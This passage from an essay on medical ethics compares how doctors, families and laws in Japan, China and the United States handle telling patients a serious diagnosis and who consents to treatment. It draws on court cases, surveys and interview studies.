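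Five years later, the Supreme Court of Japan's *1998 (O) 1081* (2000) gave a patient's wishes much more protection. A Jehovah's Witness with a liver tumour had left a hospital that would not operate without a blood transfusion. She found a surgeon known for bloodless operations, told him that she would refuse blood in any circumstances, and signed a statement releasing the hospital from liability. The hospital's policy was to give blood anyway if a patient would otherwise die, but nobody told her. She lost more than two litres of blood during the operation, and the doctors gave her a transfusion. She lived for almost five more years.

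The court held unanimously that a patient's personal rights include refusing a transfusion on religious grounds. The doctors should have explained the policy and let her decide whether to have the operation there. They owed her compensation for distress, even though they had probably saved her life. A doctor who cares only about the patient's health has no reason to accept this ruling, so it is a clear case of judges requiring deference. But the judges faulted the doctors for their silence and did not say that a hospital must let such a patient die.

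In a breast cancer case from around the same time, the court held that a surgeon should have told his patient about an operation that would save most of her breast, even though doctors did not yet regard the operation as established. He knew that keeping the breast mattered to her because she had given him a letter describing how she felt about losing it.

A 2002 Supreme Court ruling gave the family a legal role again. A doctor had treated a man with terminal lung cancer as an outpatient without telling him or his relatives. Masaki, Ishimoto and Asai (2014), in *Contemporary issues concerning informed consent in Japan*, report that the court did not require the doctor to tell the patient. If he chose not to, however, he had to contact the family, tell them, and discuss whether the patient should know. Takanami describes what appears to be the same case in the lower courts, where the judges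 reasoned that relatives who knew could have arranged suitable care and spent more time with the patient. The patient might also have wanted to spend his time differently, but the doctor had no duty to tell him.

Two 2007 decisions of the Nagoya District Court show how this works. In one, a doctor had told a man that he had prostate cancer. The man declined further aggressive treatment and died three years later, and his relatives complained that nobody had told them. They lost because a doctor who has informed the patient has no further duty to the family. In the other, described by Huang in *Whether It Is A Breach of the Duty of Disclosure*, the relatives of a man with terminal liver cancer had insisted that his doctor hide the name of the disease. The doctor explained the treatment, the man agreed to it, and he died of bleeding. The relatives sued, arguing that he had wrongly believed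 the treatment could cure him, but they also lost.

Under these rulings, a doctor must tell either the patient or the family, and may choose to tell only the family. American courts did not generally require doctors to name the disease either, and *Canterbury* also left relatives a small role. But the *Canterbury* court treated silence towards the patient as an exception, while Japanese judges left doctors much wider discretion.

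### How many patients doctors told

The profession and the government disagreed openly about telling patients. In 1989 a government task force that included people from outside medicine recommended telling more patients, after checking that they were psychologically stable, able to decide, on good terms with their family and doctors, and well supported. A year later the Japan Medical Association's bioethics council, whose members were all doctors, applied the same four conditions but concluded that doctors should tell only the rare patient who satisfied all four.

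From 1996, the government let doctors bill the national health system for documenting that they had told a patient the diagnosis and treatment plan. This was a real incentive in a country that keeps medical fees low. A 1997 amendment to the Medical Care Act added a duty to try to give patients a proper explanation and gain their understanding. This was weaker than a duty to obtain consent, and Miyata and colleagues wrote in 2004 that there was still no law requiring doctors to obtain it.

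The figures in the table come from Powell, from Uchida and Okada, from Maeda and colleagues, from The Japan Times' *Japan's take on the issue of diagnosis* (2005), and from a study of brain tumours that *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* summarises.

| Date | Who was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Doctors | 13% said they usually told patients of a cancer |
| 1993 and 1998 | Cancer disclosure in one study | Rose from 27% to 71% |
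| Mid-1990s | Bereaved families of cancer patients, in a newspaper survey | 40% said the patient had been told |
| 1998–2002 | 87 patients with terminal liver cancer at one hospital, none told on admission | 59 died without being told |
| 2005 | Terminally ill patients at 140 hospitals | Hospitals told 46% of patients and nearly all families |
| 2011 | Patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer that is usually fatal | Doctors told 44% of those under 60 and 41% of those over 70 |

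The later figures are for people who were dying or had an especially grim disease, whom doctors are more reluctant to tell. They therefore don't show that disclosure fell after reaching 71%, and 46% is a poor guide to what a Japanese patient with a treatable cancer can expect today.

Maeda and colleagues followed the fifty-nine patients who died without being told they had cancer. All were men between fifty-one and sixty-six, and fifty-two had been to university, so poor education, which might explain doctors' silence in Singapore, cannot explain it here. The hospital's policy was to tell none of them. Most had worked it out after about seven months. One suspected that his family and doctors were hiding something and begged the interviewer for information. Another said near the end that he was grateful to everyone for not telling him.

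The researchers concluded that the men accepted death peacefully. But they had no comparison group of informed patients, and they left out the twenty-five who had learned the truth by asking. They also had every man sign a consent form that described the interviews as research on patient satisfaction, because an honest description would have revealed that he was dying.

### What families kept

Japan's experience supports the idea that the same norm arrived there later, as far as informing patients is concerned. In 1992, 13% of Japanese doctors usually told patients they had cancer, close to the 10% or so of Chicago doctors who preferred to tell them in 1961, and the change that followed was also fast. As in America, the public wanted to know before most doctors were willing to tell. The *Asahi* newspaper found that 59% of people in 1989 and 76% in 2000 would want to be told if they had cancer.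 Japanese bioethicists took the idea of informed consent from the United States, so the change was not independent. But this influence does not explain why so many ordinary people wanted to know, and the new fee only gave doctors a reason to do what most of their patients already wanted.

Decisions about treatment changed less. The official Japanese translation of "informed consent", adopted in 1990, means "explanation and consent", and Masaki and colleagues complain that doctors often say they have "done" informed consent to a patient when they have explained something to her. American doctors understood informed consent in much the same way in 1982. *Defining futile life-prolonging treatments through Neo-Socratic Dialogue* explains that no Japanese law names a representative for a patient who can no longer decide, and that by convention her family decides for her. *Grounds for surrogate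 decision-making in Japanese clinical practice* found that relatives making these decisions weigh their own preferences and the burden of care as well as what the patient would have wanted. Akabayashi and Nakazawa add that few people write advance directives, and that many prefer to leave decisions in an emergency to their family.

Some of this is patients choosing to delegate, and a doctor who respects that choice is deferring to them. *Japanese cancer patient participation in and satisfaction with treatment-related decision-making* cites a study of diabetic outpatients in which 71% wanted to share decisions with their doctor, 17% wanted a passive role and 12% an active one. Families can also sway doctors outside Japan. *International comparison of physicians' attitudes toward refusal of treatment* found that doctors in Japan, Britain and the United States were all more likely to force treatment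 on a patient with anorexia if the family asked for it.

But where patients have not delegated anything, the family's power looks more like a habit than a shared preference. Most of the Tokyo respondents wanted to hear before their relatives and would not let them withhold the truth. Yet Ko Kawagoe, who runs a home-care clinic in Tokyo, told The Japan Times that he ultimately respects the family's wishes. Younger people in the survey by Ruhnke and colleagues gave less weight to families and doctors, so this power may fade, though they may come to rely on their children as they age. The Tokyo survey cannot settle this because it left out everyone over sixty, who are most likely to have cancer and to have a son or daughter speak to the doctor for them.

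## China: family consent in law and in hospitals

Relatives' power over a competent patient's treatment rested mostly on custom in Japan, but in China it was written into regulations. For decades, Chinese hospitals needed a relative's signature before most operations. The law now gives the decision to the patient, with exceptions, but doctors still commonly tell the family bad news first.

### Who hears, who signs and what the patient learns

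Li, Walker and Nie (2025) interviewed thirteen patients, fourteen relatives and nine health workers in Beijing and Tianjin in 2018 for *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*. Most of the health workers said they told the family the news and kept it from the patient unless they knew the family wanted the patient informed. One doctor seated patients where they could not overhear. Relatives passed on benign results and good prognoses, but usually held back a malignant diagnosis or serious risks. When patients asked, doctors typically changed the subject or sent them back to their families.

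Relatives interviewed more recently described much the same routine. For *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed forty-one relatives of cancer patients in Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, between June 2024 and July 2025. Families told patients they had a "lump" or an inflammation, and one described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. Many revealed the truth in stages, often after an operation had gone well. Some relatives had more say than others. In one family, the eldest uncle refused to let anyone tell the grandmother, the brother who was paying most of the bills agreed with him, and the others went along. In another, the siblings left the decision to their eldest sister and told their mother.

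A patient can lose her say in her treatment on the day she arrives, by signing the admission paperwork. According to Li and colleagues, hospitals usually ask patients on admission to sign a consent form and name a healthcare proxy. In most cases the proxy takes over immediately, even if the patient is competent, and the doctor stops consulting her. It is hard to call this delegation voluntary, because surgical departments could turn away patients who refused to name a proxy, except in emergencies, and a patient may sign before she knows what is wrong with her.

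Chinese studies from 2007 and 2008, which Li and colleagues summarise, found that relatives signed between 49% and 70% of consent forms, patients signed 23% to 30%, and both signed about 8%. These figures are old, and regulations at the time required a relative's signature, so they partly measure compliance with the rules. A patient's signature is also not good evidence that she made the decision. In *Obligation, Informed Consent, and Health-Care Reforms in China*, Liu (2024) reports that some doctors let the family decide and then have the patient sign.

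Studies of what patients know are more informative. In one 2018 study, 77 of 124 cancer patients (62%) did not know their diagnosis before chemotherapy. Those patients cannot have given informed consent to the treatment, whatever they had signed. Many patients find out eventually. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* describes a Chinese study of 97 patients who knew they had cancer. Of these, 60 had worked it out from their records or their relatives' behaviour, and doctors had told only 20.

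In 2022, Xu and Yuan asked 368 doctors aged thirty-five or under what they would do when relatives accompany a seriously ill patient (*Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors*, 2024).

| The doctor would... | Patient under 60 | Competent patient aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| tell only the patient | 5% | 4% |
| tell the family too, unless the patient objects | 69% | 40% |
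| tell the family too, even if the patient objects | 10% | 27% |
| tell the family first and let them tell the patient | 16% | 29% |
| hide the illness from the patient if the family asks | 73% | 80% |

The percentages are rough because the researchers recruited the doctors through one another, all from top-ranked hospitals. But about three-quarters of these doctors would hide an illness from a patient at the family's request, even though they trained after Chinese medical schools had begun to teach informed consent. As in Singapore, older patients fare worse. More than half of the doctors would go to an older patient's children first or tell the children against the patient's wishes.

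### From the work unit's signature to the patient's consent

In 1982 the Ministry of Health required the patient's family or work unit to sign before any operation except surgery on the body's surface. The work unit was the patient's employer, which often paid for medical care. *Improving Chinese patients' autonomy in medical decision-making through policy frameworks* points out that this rule left patients unable to decide about their own treatment. Nothing in Confucian ethics gives an employer authority over an employee's body, so the rule probably had more to do with who paid and who would take responsibility if the operation went wrong.

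In 1994 the State Council, China's cabinet, began requiring the patient's own consent but still required a relative's consent and signature. Patients could now refuse an operation, though their families could still prevent one they wanted. A 1998 law required doctors to inform patients or their families truthfully while avoiding harm to the patient, which left doctors free to choose whom to tell.

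The family's veto became a national controversy in November 2007. Li Liyun, who was twenty-two and nearly nine months pregnant, arrived at a Beijing hospital with severe pneumonia. The doctors wanted to perform a caesarean immediately. Her partner, Xiao Zhijun, insisted she only had a cold. She fell into a coma, and the doctors spent three hours trying to persuade him to sign. According to *Patient privacy and autonomy*, he finally wrote on the form that he would "refuse the caesarean section, and bear the consequences". She and the baby died. Her parents sued, but a court held in 2009 that the hospital had done nothing wrong, and an appeal failed the next year.

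The couple were migrant workers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Poverty, lack of information fatal for Chinese woman, baby* reports that they sometimes went three days without food. Xiao earned 700 yuan a month, according to Shine, a Shanghai news site, and a caesarean cost about 7,000. Xinhua's *Woman's death sparks call for gov't aid to poor* (2007) explains that migrants did not qualify for the new urban health insurance. The hospital offered to operate for free, but Xiao did not believe the offer, according to Beijing Review's *Should Doctors Be Allowed to Impose Operations on Patients?* (2007). His poverty and distrust may explain why he refused, but not why his refusal stopped the doctors, who had a dying patient and no evidence that she objected. Xu and Yuan think the doctors mainly feared a complaint from him.

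A 2009 law on civil wrongs required doctors to seek a relative's written consent where it was not appropriate to inform the patient. In 2017, a woman in labour at a hospital in Yulin, in north-west China, jumped to her death. Li and colleagues report that she had asked for a caesarean and that the hospital had followed her family, who disapproved, though they note that the details are disputed. The hospital may have refused on medical grounds. But if it refused because her relatives did, they could still overrule a conscious adult eight years after the law had changed.

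Two newer laws put the patient first more clearly. Article 32 of the *Law on the Promotion of Basic Medical and Health Care*, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed in 2019, gives citizens a right to informed consent concerning their illness, treatment, risks and costs. It took effect in June 2020. The *Civil Code of China*, which the National People's Congress passed in 2020 and which took effect in January 2021, requires doctors to explain the illness and treatment to the patient. Before surgery or other special treatment, Article 1219 also requires them to explain the risks and alternatives and obtain the patient's express consent. If they don't, the hospital must pay for any harm that results.

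### What the law still leaves to relatives

Both laws let doctors turn to close relatives for consent when it is "impossible or inappropriate" to explain things to the patient. "Impossible" plainly covers an unconscious patient, but neither article defines "inappropriate". Read narrowly, the word describes therapeutic privilege. But unlike *Canterbury*, the Chinese articles do not forbid doctors to stay silent just to prevent a refusal, so a doctor can treat any worried family's request as proof that telling the patient would be inappropriate. Xu and Yuan note that no Chinese law expressly allows doctors to hide an illness because relatives ask them to.

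The Code's definition of relatives includes spouses, parents, children, siblings, grandparents and grandchildren, but the Code does not rank them. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent* finds that there is no rule for settling disagreements among them and that the limits on a family's power to override a competent patient are unclear. An unmarried partner is not on the list, so if Li Liyun and Xiao were not legally married, he would have no authority to refuse for her today.

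Article 1220 lets the head of a hospital approve emergency treatment when the hospital cannot obtain consent from the patient or a close relative. This clearly covers a relative the hospital cannot reach, but it is less clear whether it covers a husband who is in the ward and refuses. Under Article 1224, a hospital is not liable for harm that occurs because a patient or close relative did not cooperate with proper treatment, unless the hospital was also at fault. A cautious doctor therefore still has a legal reason to wait when a husband refuses.

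Article 1226 also arguably counts against the usual practice, because it makes hospitals liable if they reveal a patient's private information without her consent. Read literally, this would apply to a doctor who tells a competent woman's son her diagnosis before she has heard it.

### Fan's argument for the family

The philosopher Ruiping Fan gave the best-known defence of family-led consent in 1997. He distinguished a Western principle of autonomy, under which the individual decides, from an East Asian one, under which people should be able to make decisions "harmoniously in cooperation with other relevant persons", free from outside control. Under the East Asian principle, a representative of the family talks to the doctor, consults the patient and the other relatives, and signs the form. If a competent patient and her family disagree, the doctor should not simply do what she wants. Fan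 also thinks a medical decision should serve both the patient's present desires and her long-term good as her family and community understand it.

His argument is stronger than the claim that Chinese patients are too fragile to be told the truth. A serious illness changes the lives of everyone who will nurse the patient, pay for her treatment or mourn her, so it is not obvious that she alone should decide. Wang, Ma and Yuen, in *Informed Consent in Chinese Medical Practice*, likewise defend the whole family as the decision-maker. Others have argued that informed consent does not apply in China at all, because it rests on Western individualism.

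But the patient must take part in harmonious cooperation. *Breaking bad news* (Tse, Chong and Fok, 2004) distinguishes three cases: the family decides together with the patient, decides because she asked it to, or decides alone although she wants to be involved. Fan's principle supports the first two but cannot easily support the third, because a woman who thinks she has an inflammation is not cooperating in a decision about her cancer. If the patient knows the truth and still disagrees with her family, Fan's view does conflict with deference, because it denies her the last word.

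Tse and colleagues also dispute that Chinese tradition favours concealment. Truthfulness (*cheng*) is a central virtue in the Confucian classic *Doctrine of the Mean*. They found no advice to withhold bad news in three chapters of a large collection of old medical texts. Li Chan, a physician of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), summed up the doctor's obligation as "no deceit", well over a century before Percival recommended lying to some patients. These texts are good evidence against a timeless Chinese custom of concealment, but weaker evidence that doctors told patients the truth. In one of the passages, the word Tse and colleagues translate as "patient" (*bingjia*) usually includes the patient's household, so a doctor could have obeyed Li Chan by telling the family.

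The bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie, whose work Liu discusses, replies that informed consent also protects trust between doctors and patients, which everyone needs, so it is not merely an individualist idea. He adds that relatives have unequal power and that some may refuse treatment because of its cost. Fan's account of the family as a unit obscures this danger. A son who will pay for his mother's chemotherapy has a financial interest that may conflict with her interests, and she cannot object to his decision if she does not know she has cancer.

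### Whether concealment protects patients

Many of the relatives and patients whom Li and colleagues interviewed believed that bad news could kill. One patient described an uncle who had stopped eating because he thought he had stomach cancer, and who asked for food as soon as he heard it was only gastritis. The story shows that fear can make someone stop eating, but not that lying to a cancer patient would save the patient, because the uncle did not have cancer. The health workers said they rarely saw bad news hasten death or lead to suicide.

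The same interviews include a clear case of harm from concealment. A woman with acute leukaemia kept refusing a bone marrow transplant because her husband had told her that she had "some problems" and would recover with infusions. She learned the truth more than a year after the diagnosis and then agreed to the transplant. Other patients described anger and loneliness when relatives and doctors avoided their questions. Twelve of the thirteen patients had reacted badly to their diagnosis at first, but eight said they later accepted it.

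The interviews cannot show how often concealment does harm, because the researchers avoided patients who still did not know. *Hospice preference of the family decision-makers for cancer patients in China* left patients out for fear of revealing diagnoses their families were hiding. The evidence therefore leaves out any patients who died contented and uninformed. Larger studies still offer little support for concealment. Hu and colleagues cite a review of twenty-three studies in which telling patients the truth did not lower their overall quality of life, and fully informed patients had more vitality. Healthier patients may have been more likely to be told the truth, which would make disclosure look better than it is. Even so, there should be better evidence of serious harm from disclosure by now if preventing that harm is the main justification for concealment.

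### One rule for relatives, another for oneself

When Li and colleagues asked people to think as caregivers, most in all three groups said that family-led consent was better for patients. But most said they would not choose it for themselves. *Because this is my body* (Li, Walker and Nie, 2026), a second paper from the same interviews, reports that many cited a patient's rights and autonomy. People explained the difference between their two answers by "psychological resilience", the capacity to bear bad news. They thought they had enough of it and many other patients did not.

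If most people are strong enough to hear a diagnosis, most of the relatives they want to protect are strong enough too, so they cannot all be right to withhold it. Fetters described this cancer disclosure paradox in Japan, and in China too, loving relatives can misjudge what a patient wants. One relative thought silence was safer, but admitted that families could not tell what a patient wanted because they never discussed it with her.

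Thirty-six interviews in two large cities cannot show how common this is, but Hu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a similar gap. About 90% of Chinese cancer patients in six studies wanted to know their diagnosis, while half of the relatives in five studies chose to hide it. The studies of relatives varied widely, and the average share who hid the diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

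More Chinese cancer patients strongly want information than strongly want control over the final decision. *Examining cancer patient preferences during three stages of decision making* (2025) measured the preferences of 1,422 patients at four hospitals in 2021. It found that 93% had a strong preference for receiving information and 96% for discussing treatment options, but only 62% for controlling the final decision. Few wanted to decide alone, and 74% wanted their family to take an equal part. One relative in the Beijing and Tianjin interviews said that nobody should respect a patient's refusal of a treatment that could save her life.

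The survey left out anyone who did not know where their cancer was, and so excluded many of the patients whose families had deceived them. Its participants may have been unusually keen to know or had unusually open families. This bias makes the lower figure for control more striking, because even among patients who knew about their cancer, many did not want to make the final choice. *Shared decision-making experiences regarding urinary diversion among Chinese patients* found that some people with bladder cancer delegate it to doctors. Most patients in the large survey seem to want the first of Tse and colleagues' arrangements, in which patient and family decide together, but a preference for equal participation does not settle who should prevail if they disagree.

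### Disputes, money and culture

Culture is the usual explanation for family-led consent in China, but doctors also have reason to fear patients' relatives. Families have attacked doctors and gathered in hospitals to demand compensation. If a patient dies, the Civil Code lets close relatives sue, so a doctor is safer if the relatives, and not only the patient, are satisfied. One health worker told Li and colleagues that surgical departments insisted on proxies because using them reduced disputes with families.

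Paying for care also gives relatives influence. Liu describes how the government cut hospitals' funding after 1978 and expected them to earn more of their income. More than half of city residents once had no health insurance, and hospitals often made doctors and their departments cover unpaid bills. Doctors therefore needed the agreement of whoever was going to pay, who was often not the patient.

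Among the young doctors who would inform the family, only 18% gave avoiding disputes as their main reason. More said that illness affects the whole family (41%) or that relatives help patients decide better (40%). Doctors may understate a motive that makes them look selfish. The share citing disputes rose to 31% among those who would tell a younger patient's family against the patient's wishes, though this group included only 35 doctors. A survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, cited by Hu and colleagues, suggests that many do not follow their own ideals. About 71% supported telling patients directly, but 72% left the decision to the family.

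Fear of disputes can explain why doctors give in, but not why families ask them to conceal the diagnosis. The relatives in Jiangsu said they wanted to protect the patient, and some resisted doctors who told them that she had a right to know. Doctors would have little to fear from telling patients if families did not object. So the threat of disputes probably preserves families' existing preference for concealment and keeps doctors following it after many of them have stopped sharing it.

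Money also explains only part of the practice. Government insurance covered 89% of the patients in the large survey of 2021, yet most of the young doctors questioned a year later said they would hide an illness if the family asked. Insured patients can still face large bills, so this does not rule out money as a cause. But doctors in Japan routinely told the family first even when the country had a national health system, which suggests that the practice does not depend on patients being uninsured.

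Confucian culture also cannot be the whole explanation. American doctors concealed cancer diagnoses in 1961 without a Confucian tradition, and Hong Kong shares much of that tradition but had different institutions under British rule. Tse and colleagues cite a study from the early 1990s in which Hong Kong doctors had told 68% of 133 terminal cancer patients their diagnosis, though often incompletely. More than twenty years later, only 38% of the patients in the mainland chemotherapy study knew theirs. The two samples are not closely comparable, but a shared tradition does not easily explain a gap in this direction. In a 1996 survey, 95% of 1,136 people in Hong Kong wanted information even if the news was bad.

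Most plausibly, families want to keep information from patients to protect them, and this is hard to refuse because doctors fear disputes and patients depend on their relatives' money. If so, changing the consent form will achieve little by itself. A doctor is more likely to tell a patient before her relatives if they cannot easily punish him for it, and the patient is more likely to ask if she does not need their money for treatment.

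## What patients in the United States want

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why some patients are not told their diagnosis. Comparing groups within one country, such as old and young patients in Singapore, makes this somewhat easier. If groups living under the same American rules disagree about who should hear bad news, the rules cannot be the reason they disagree.

### Older people in Los Angeles

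*Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 800 people aged sixty-five or over at thirty-one senior centres in Los Angeles County. The sample had 200 people from each of four groups, European Americans, African Americans, Mexican Americans and Korean Americans, recruited from areas with similar ranges of income. Each interviewer came from the same ethnic group as the respondent. All the Korean and Mexican Americans chose to speak their native language rather than English.

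The interviewers described an imaginary patient with incurable cancer that had spread to several parts of the body. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should tell the patient that death was likely, and whether the family should be told each of these facts. They then asked respondents to suppose that the patient had become very ill and that machines could prolong life for a little while, perhaps uncomfortably. Respondents said whether the patient, the family or the doctor should mainly decide about using the machines.

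| | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient the diagnosis | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| Tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| Let the patient decide about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family, so the groups disagreed only about whether the patient should also be told. Most Korean Americans (57%) and 45% of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide about life support. But about a third of European Americans also wanted someone other than the patient to decide.

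Ethnicity remained the strongest predictor of people's answers after the researchers controlled for age, religion, schooling, income and experience of illness, but opinions also varied within groups. Among Korean Americans, 25% of those over eighty favoured telling the patient the diagnosis, compared with 52% of those who were younger. Among European Americans, 52% of Jewish respondents were willing to have a doctor tell a patient that death was likely, compared with 75% of the others.

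These questions were about "a patient", not the respondent. In Japan and China, many people who wanted to know their own diagnosis would have hidden the same news from a relative. So the 47% may understate how many older Korean Americans would want to know their own cancer diagnosis. The wording doesn't explain the gap between the groups as easily, since all four answered the same questions, unless Korean Americans were more likely to picture a parent or spouse.

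The researchers also measured acculturation, meaning how far people had adopted the surrounding culture, by asking what language they used, what media they followed and whom they spent time with. About a fifth of the Mexican Americans surveyed scored high. Of these, 83% thought a doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the other Mexican Americans, and 62% favoured telling the patient about a terminal prognosis, compared with 44%. But the high scorers were no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support (36%, compared with 42%). Because there were only about forty of them, the survey could have missed a modest increase, but probably not one as large as the increase for diagnosis. Every Korean American surveyed scored low, so the researchers could not make the same comparison for them.

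Simply living in America does not seem to be enough to make people favour disclosure. More than 90% of the Mexican Americans had been there for at least ten years, and most of those still scored low on acculturation. We would expect this if people learn the norm of disclosure from the people they talk to. But the more acculturated Mexican Americans also had more money and schooling, and educated people may want more information in any culture. Blackhall and colleagues think that money and schooling were mainly signs of contact with English-speaking society, because neither affected the answers of European or African Americans. That inference is fair for life support but weaker for diagnosis, because almost nine in ten people in those two groups already favoured telling the patient, which left little room for schooling to make a difference.

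The immigrants had also grown up with different laws and hospitals. The survey therefore shows that people can keep a norm for decades after leaving the institutions around it, but it doesn't rule out that those institutions helped create it.

*End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twenty-six American studies and found much the same pattern as earlier research. Older Korean Americans mostly preferred to have their families make decisions and to talk about serious illness indirectly, while those who were younger, spoke better English or had lived in the country longer tended to prefer openness. Many of the older people wanted gentle care and a death at home, but they left the decisions to their children, whom they expected to do everything possible to extend their lives. A dutiful daughter might then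 choose treatment that her mother would rather avoid. None of the studies took place in a hospital, and they included few American-born Korean Americans, who would be the best test of whether these preferences fade.

### Navajo objections to speaking of harm

Also in 1995, Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes published interviews with thirty-four Navajo men and women, eight of whom worked in Western medicine. According to a summary in the Catholic Health Association's *Trends and Ideas* (1995), many Navajo believe that thought and language shape reality, and that healing requires people to think and talk "in the Beauty Way". On this view, a surgeon who lists what could go wrong in an operation makes it more likely to happen.

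Advance directives are especially awkward, because to write one a healthy person has to imagine being too ill to decide. Carrese and Rhodes asked twenty-two people about them. Three found the idea somewhat acceptable, and ten refused to discuss it because they considered it too dangerous. This put the staff of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that treats Native Americans, in a difficult position, because the agency's policy was to respect traditional beliefs when talking about death, but a federal law encouraged adults to write advance directives.

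The Navajo objection resembles Percival's warning that bad news can kill, but here the patient believes it too. A doctor who thinks that words cannot cause a haemorrhage may still defer to his patient's wish that he not mention the risk of one. If he lists the risks anyway, he harms her by her own standards, whether or not her belief is true. But she cannot weigh a risk that nobody has described, so if he stays silent, her agreement to the operation is less than informed consent.

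He also cannot assume that a Navajo patient holds this belief. Carrese and Rhodes describe it as traditional and widespread, but they point out that some Navajo are comfortable with frank talk about risks or even expect it. A patient who fears words would find even the question "Would you want to know if you had cancer?" dangerous. A doctor could instead ask, without mentioning illness, whom she would like to have with her and how she prefers to talk about her health. Carrese now recommends putting information in positive terms, involving relatives and traditional healers, and preparing patients for news that may upset them, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Ethics in the Balance* (2015).

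### Information, consultation and the final say

Americans in general are also less attached to making their own medical decisions than the law might suggest. In 2002 the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, asked 2,765 English-speaking adults how they liked to make decisions with a doctor. Almost all (96%) wanted the doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion. But 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, and 44% preferred to rely on the doctor for medical knowledge rather than look for it themselves. Women, healthier people and the better educated were more likely to want an active role, and the preference for one increased with age up to forty-five and then declined.

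African American and Hispanic respondents were more likely than others to want the doctor to decide. In Los Angeles, African Americans had answered much like European Americans, but the question there was about life support for a dying patient, and the family was one of the options. How much control people want evidently depends on what the decision is and who else might make it.

It also depends on how researchers count the answers. Many studies use the Control Preferences Scale, whose wording *Decisional Conflict About Contralateral Prophylactic Mastectomy in Patients with Breast Cancer* sets out. Patients choose among five arrangements:

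- the patient makes the final decision;
- the patient makes it after seriously considering the doctor's opinion;
- patient and doctor share responsibility for it;
- the doctor makes it after seriously considering the patient's opinion;
- the patient leaves all decisions to the doctor.

Researchers usually call the first two active and the last two passive. A woman who wants her doctor to listen carefully and then decide therefore counts as passive, along with a woman who wants no part in the decision.

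Patients' wish to take part in medical decisions seems to have grown. *Patient preferences for shared decisions* (Chewning, Bylund and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 115 English-language studies from any country. In 50% of the studies published before 2000 and 71% of the later ones, most patients preferred to share decisions. These are percentages of studies, not of patients, and the later studies did not repeat the earlier ones with the same questions. The review also found that the choice of measure affected the results, so some of the increase may come from changes in how researchers asked.

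The newest studies report very different figures. In *The role of medication timing and patient involvement in adherence to treatment*, a study of 304 people with high blood pressure, 60% preferred a passive role and 13% an active one. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* used the same scale with 71 kidney transplant recipients, of whom 8% preferred a passive role and 48% an active one. Neither was a survey of the American public. Transplant recipients may know far more about their condition than people taking pills for blood pressure, and may have learned to speak up.

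More Americans want information and consultation than want the final say, as was true of Chinese cancer patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Most patients want more info for shared decision making* reports a national survey of 1,068 American adults in which 90% wanted doctors to offer options, not just a recommendation. This is compatible with half of Americans leaving the final decision to the doctor, because someone may want to hear the options to judge whether the doctor's choice makes sense or to avoid surprises.

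Patients who let their doctor decide may still want a veto. In *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making*, some people with Parkinson's disease preferred to leave final decisions to their doctor, but said they would still have to consent to them. Patients in *Shared Decision Making in Primary Care Based Depression Treatment* insisted on making the final choice themselves, apparently because they feared that a doctor would force treatment on them. A patient's wish for control may partly reflect how much she trusts her doctor, and it could weaken if doctors became more trustworthy.

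### Asking patients who should decide

Blackhall and colleagues suggested that doctors ask each patient whether she wants to hear about her illness and make decisions herself or would prefer her family to do so, and then follow her answer, rather than apply separate rules to each ethnic group. Under this proposal, the 47% figure is a reason to ask a Korean American patient what she wants, since it is a poor guide to any one person's wishes.

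Some doctors already work this way. The Canadian palliative care staff in *Inpatient end-of-life care delivery* often met South Asian families who wanted to conceal a prognosis. They agreed only if the patient had declined the information and asked for it to go through the family. If a patient asked directly what was wrong, the staff told the truth. One doctor thought it would probably be unethical to force information on someone who had chosen to have a relative filter it.

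Families and doctors can overlook what a patient wants even when they mean well. *Cultural Differences in Patients' Preferences for Paternalism* (Thompson, Segura and colleagues, 2022) retells the case of Mrs Y, a sixty-year-old Japanese American woman with leukaemia. Her family claimed a right to keep the diagnosis from her. Her American doctors told her anyway, because they thought it essential that she make her own decisions. If Mrs Y had her own view about whether she wanted to know, the family's claim and the doctors' principle were both irrelevant.

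The right not to know has the same basis as the right to know. If a patient may refuse an operation that would save her life, it is odd to say that she may not refuse a conversation about her prognosis. How she spends her last months is her business, and she may prefer to spend them without knowing how long she is expected to live. Thompson and colleagues note that even Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose principles of medical ethics include respect for autonomy, accept that a patient may choose a paternalistic doctor. Of eighteen people in Mexico who answered Thompson's question, six preferred the doctor to have most of the control, compared with one of twenty White Americans. The researchers found respondents through their own acquaintances, so these results show only that some people have this preference.

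A serious objection is that a patient who declines to know cannot tell what she is giving up. She may imagine a hopeless cancer when she has one that surgery could cure. A doctor can reduce this problem by telling her that she faces an important choice that could affect how long she lives, before asking who should make it. Other people's interests also limit the right not to know. Someone with an infectious disease cannot reasonably refuse to be told if her husband might catch it.

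Anyone who would require every patient to hear the facts and choose has to explain why a patient's wish not to do so shouldn't count. Blackhall and colleagues remark that imposing autonomy on a patient whose deepest values oppose it may be another form of "doctor knows best". They are right about a doctor who tells an unwilling patient everything because he believes independence is good for her. A doctor who does it because he fears a lawsuit is not being paternalistic, but he still overrides her wishes.

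The objection does not count against asking her who should decide. Even asking her that forces a small choice on someone who may not want it. But if nobody asks, the doctor or the family will decide by default, and she will have had no say in that either.

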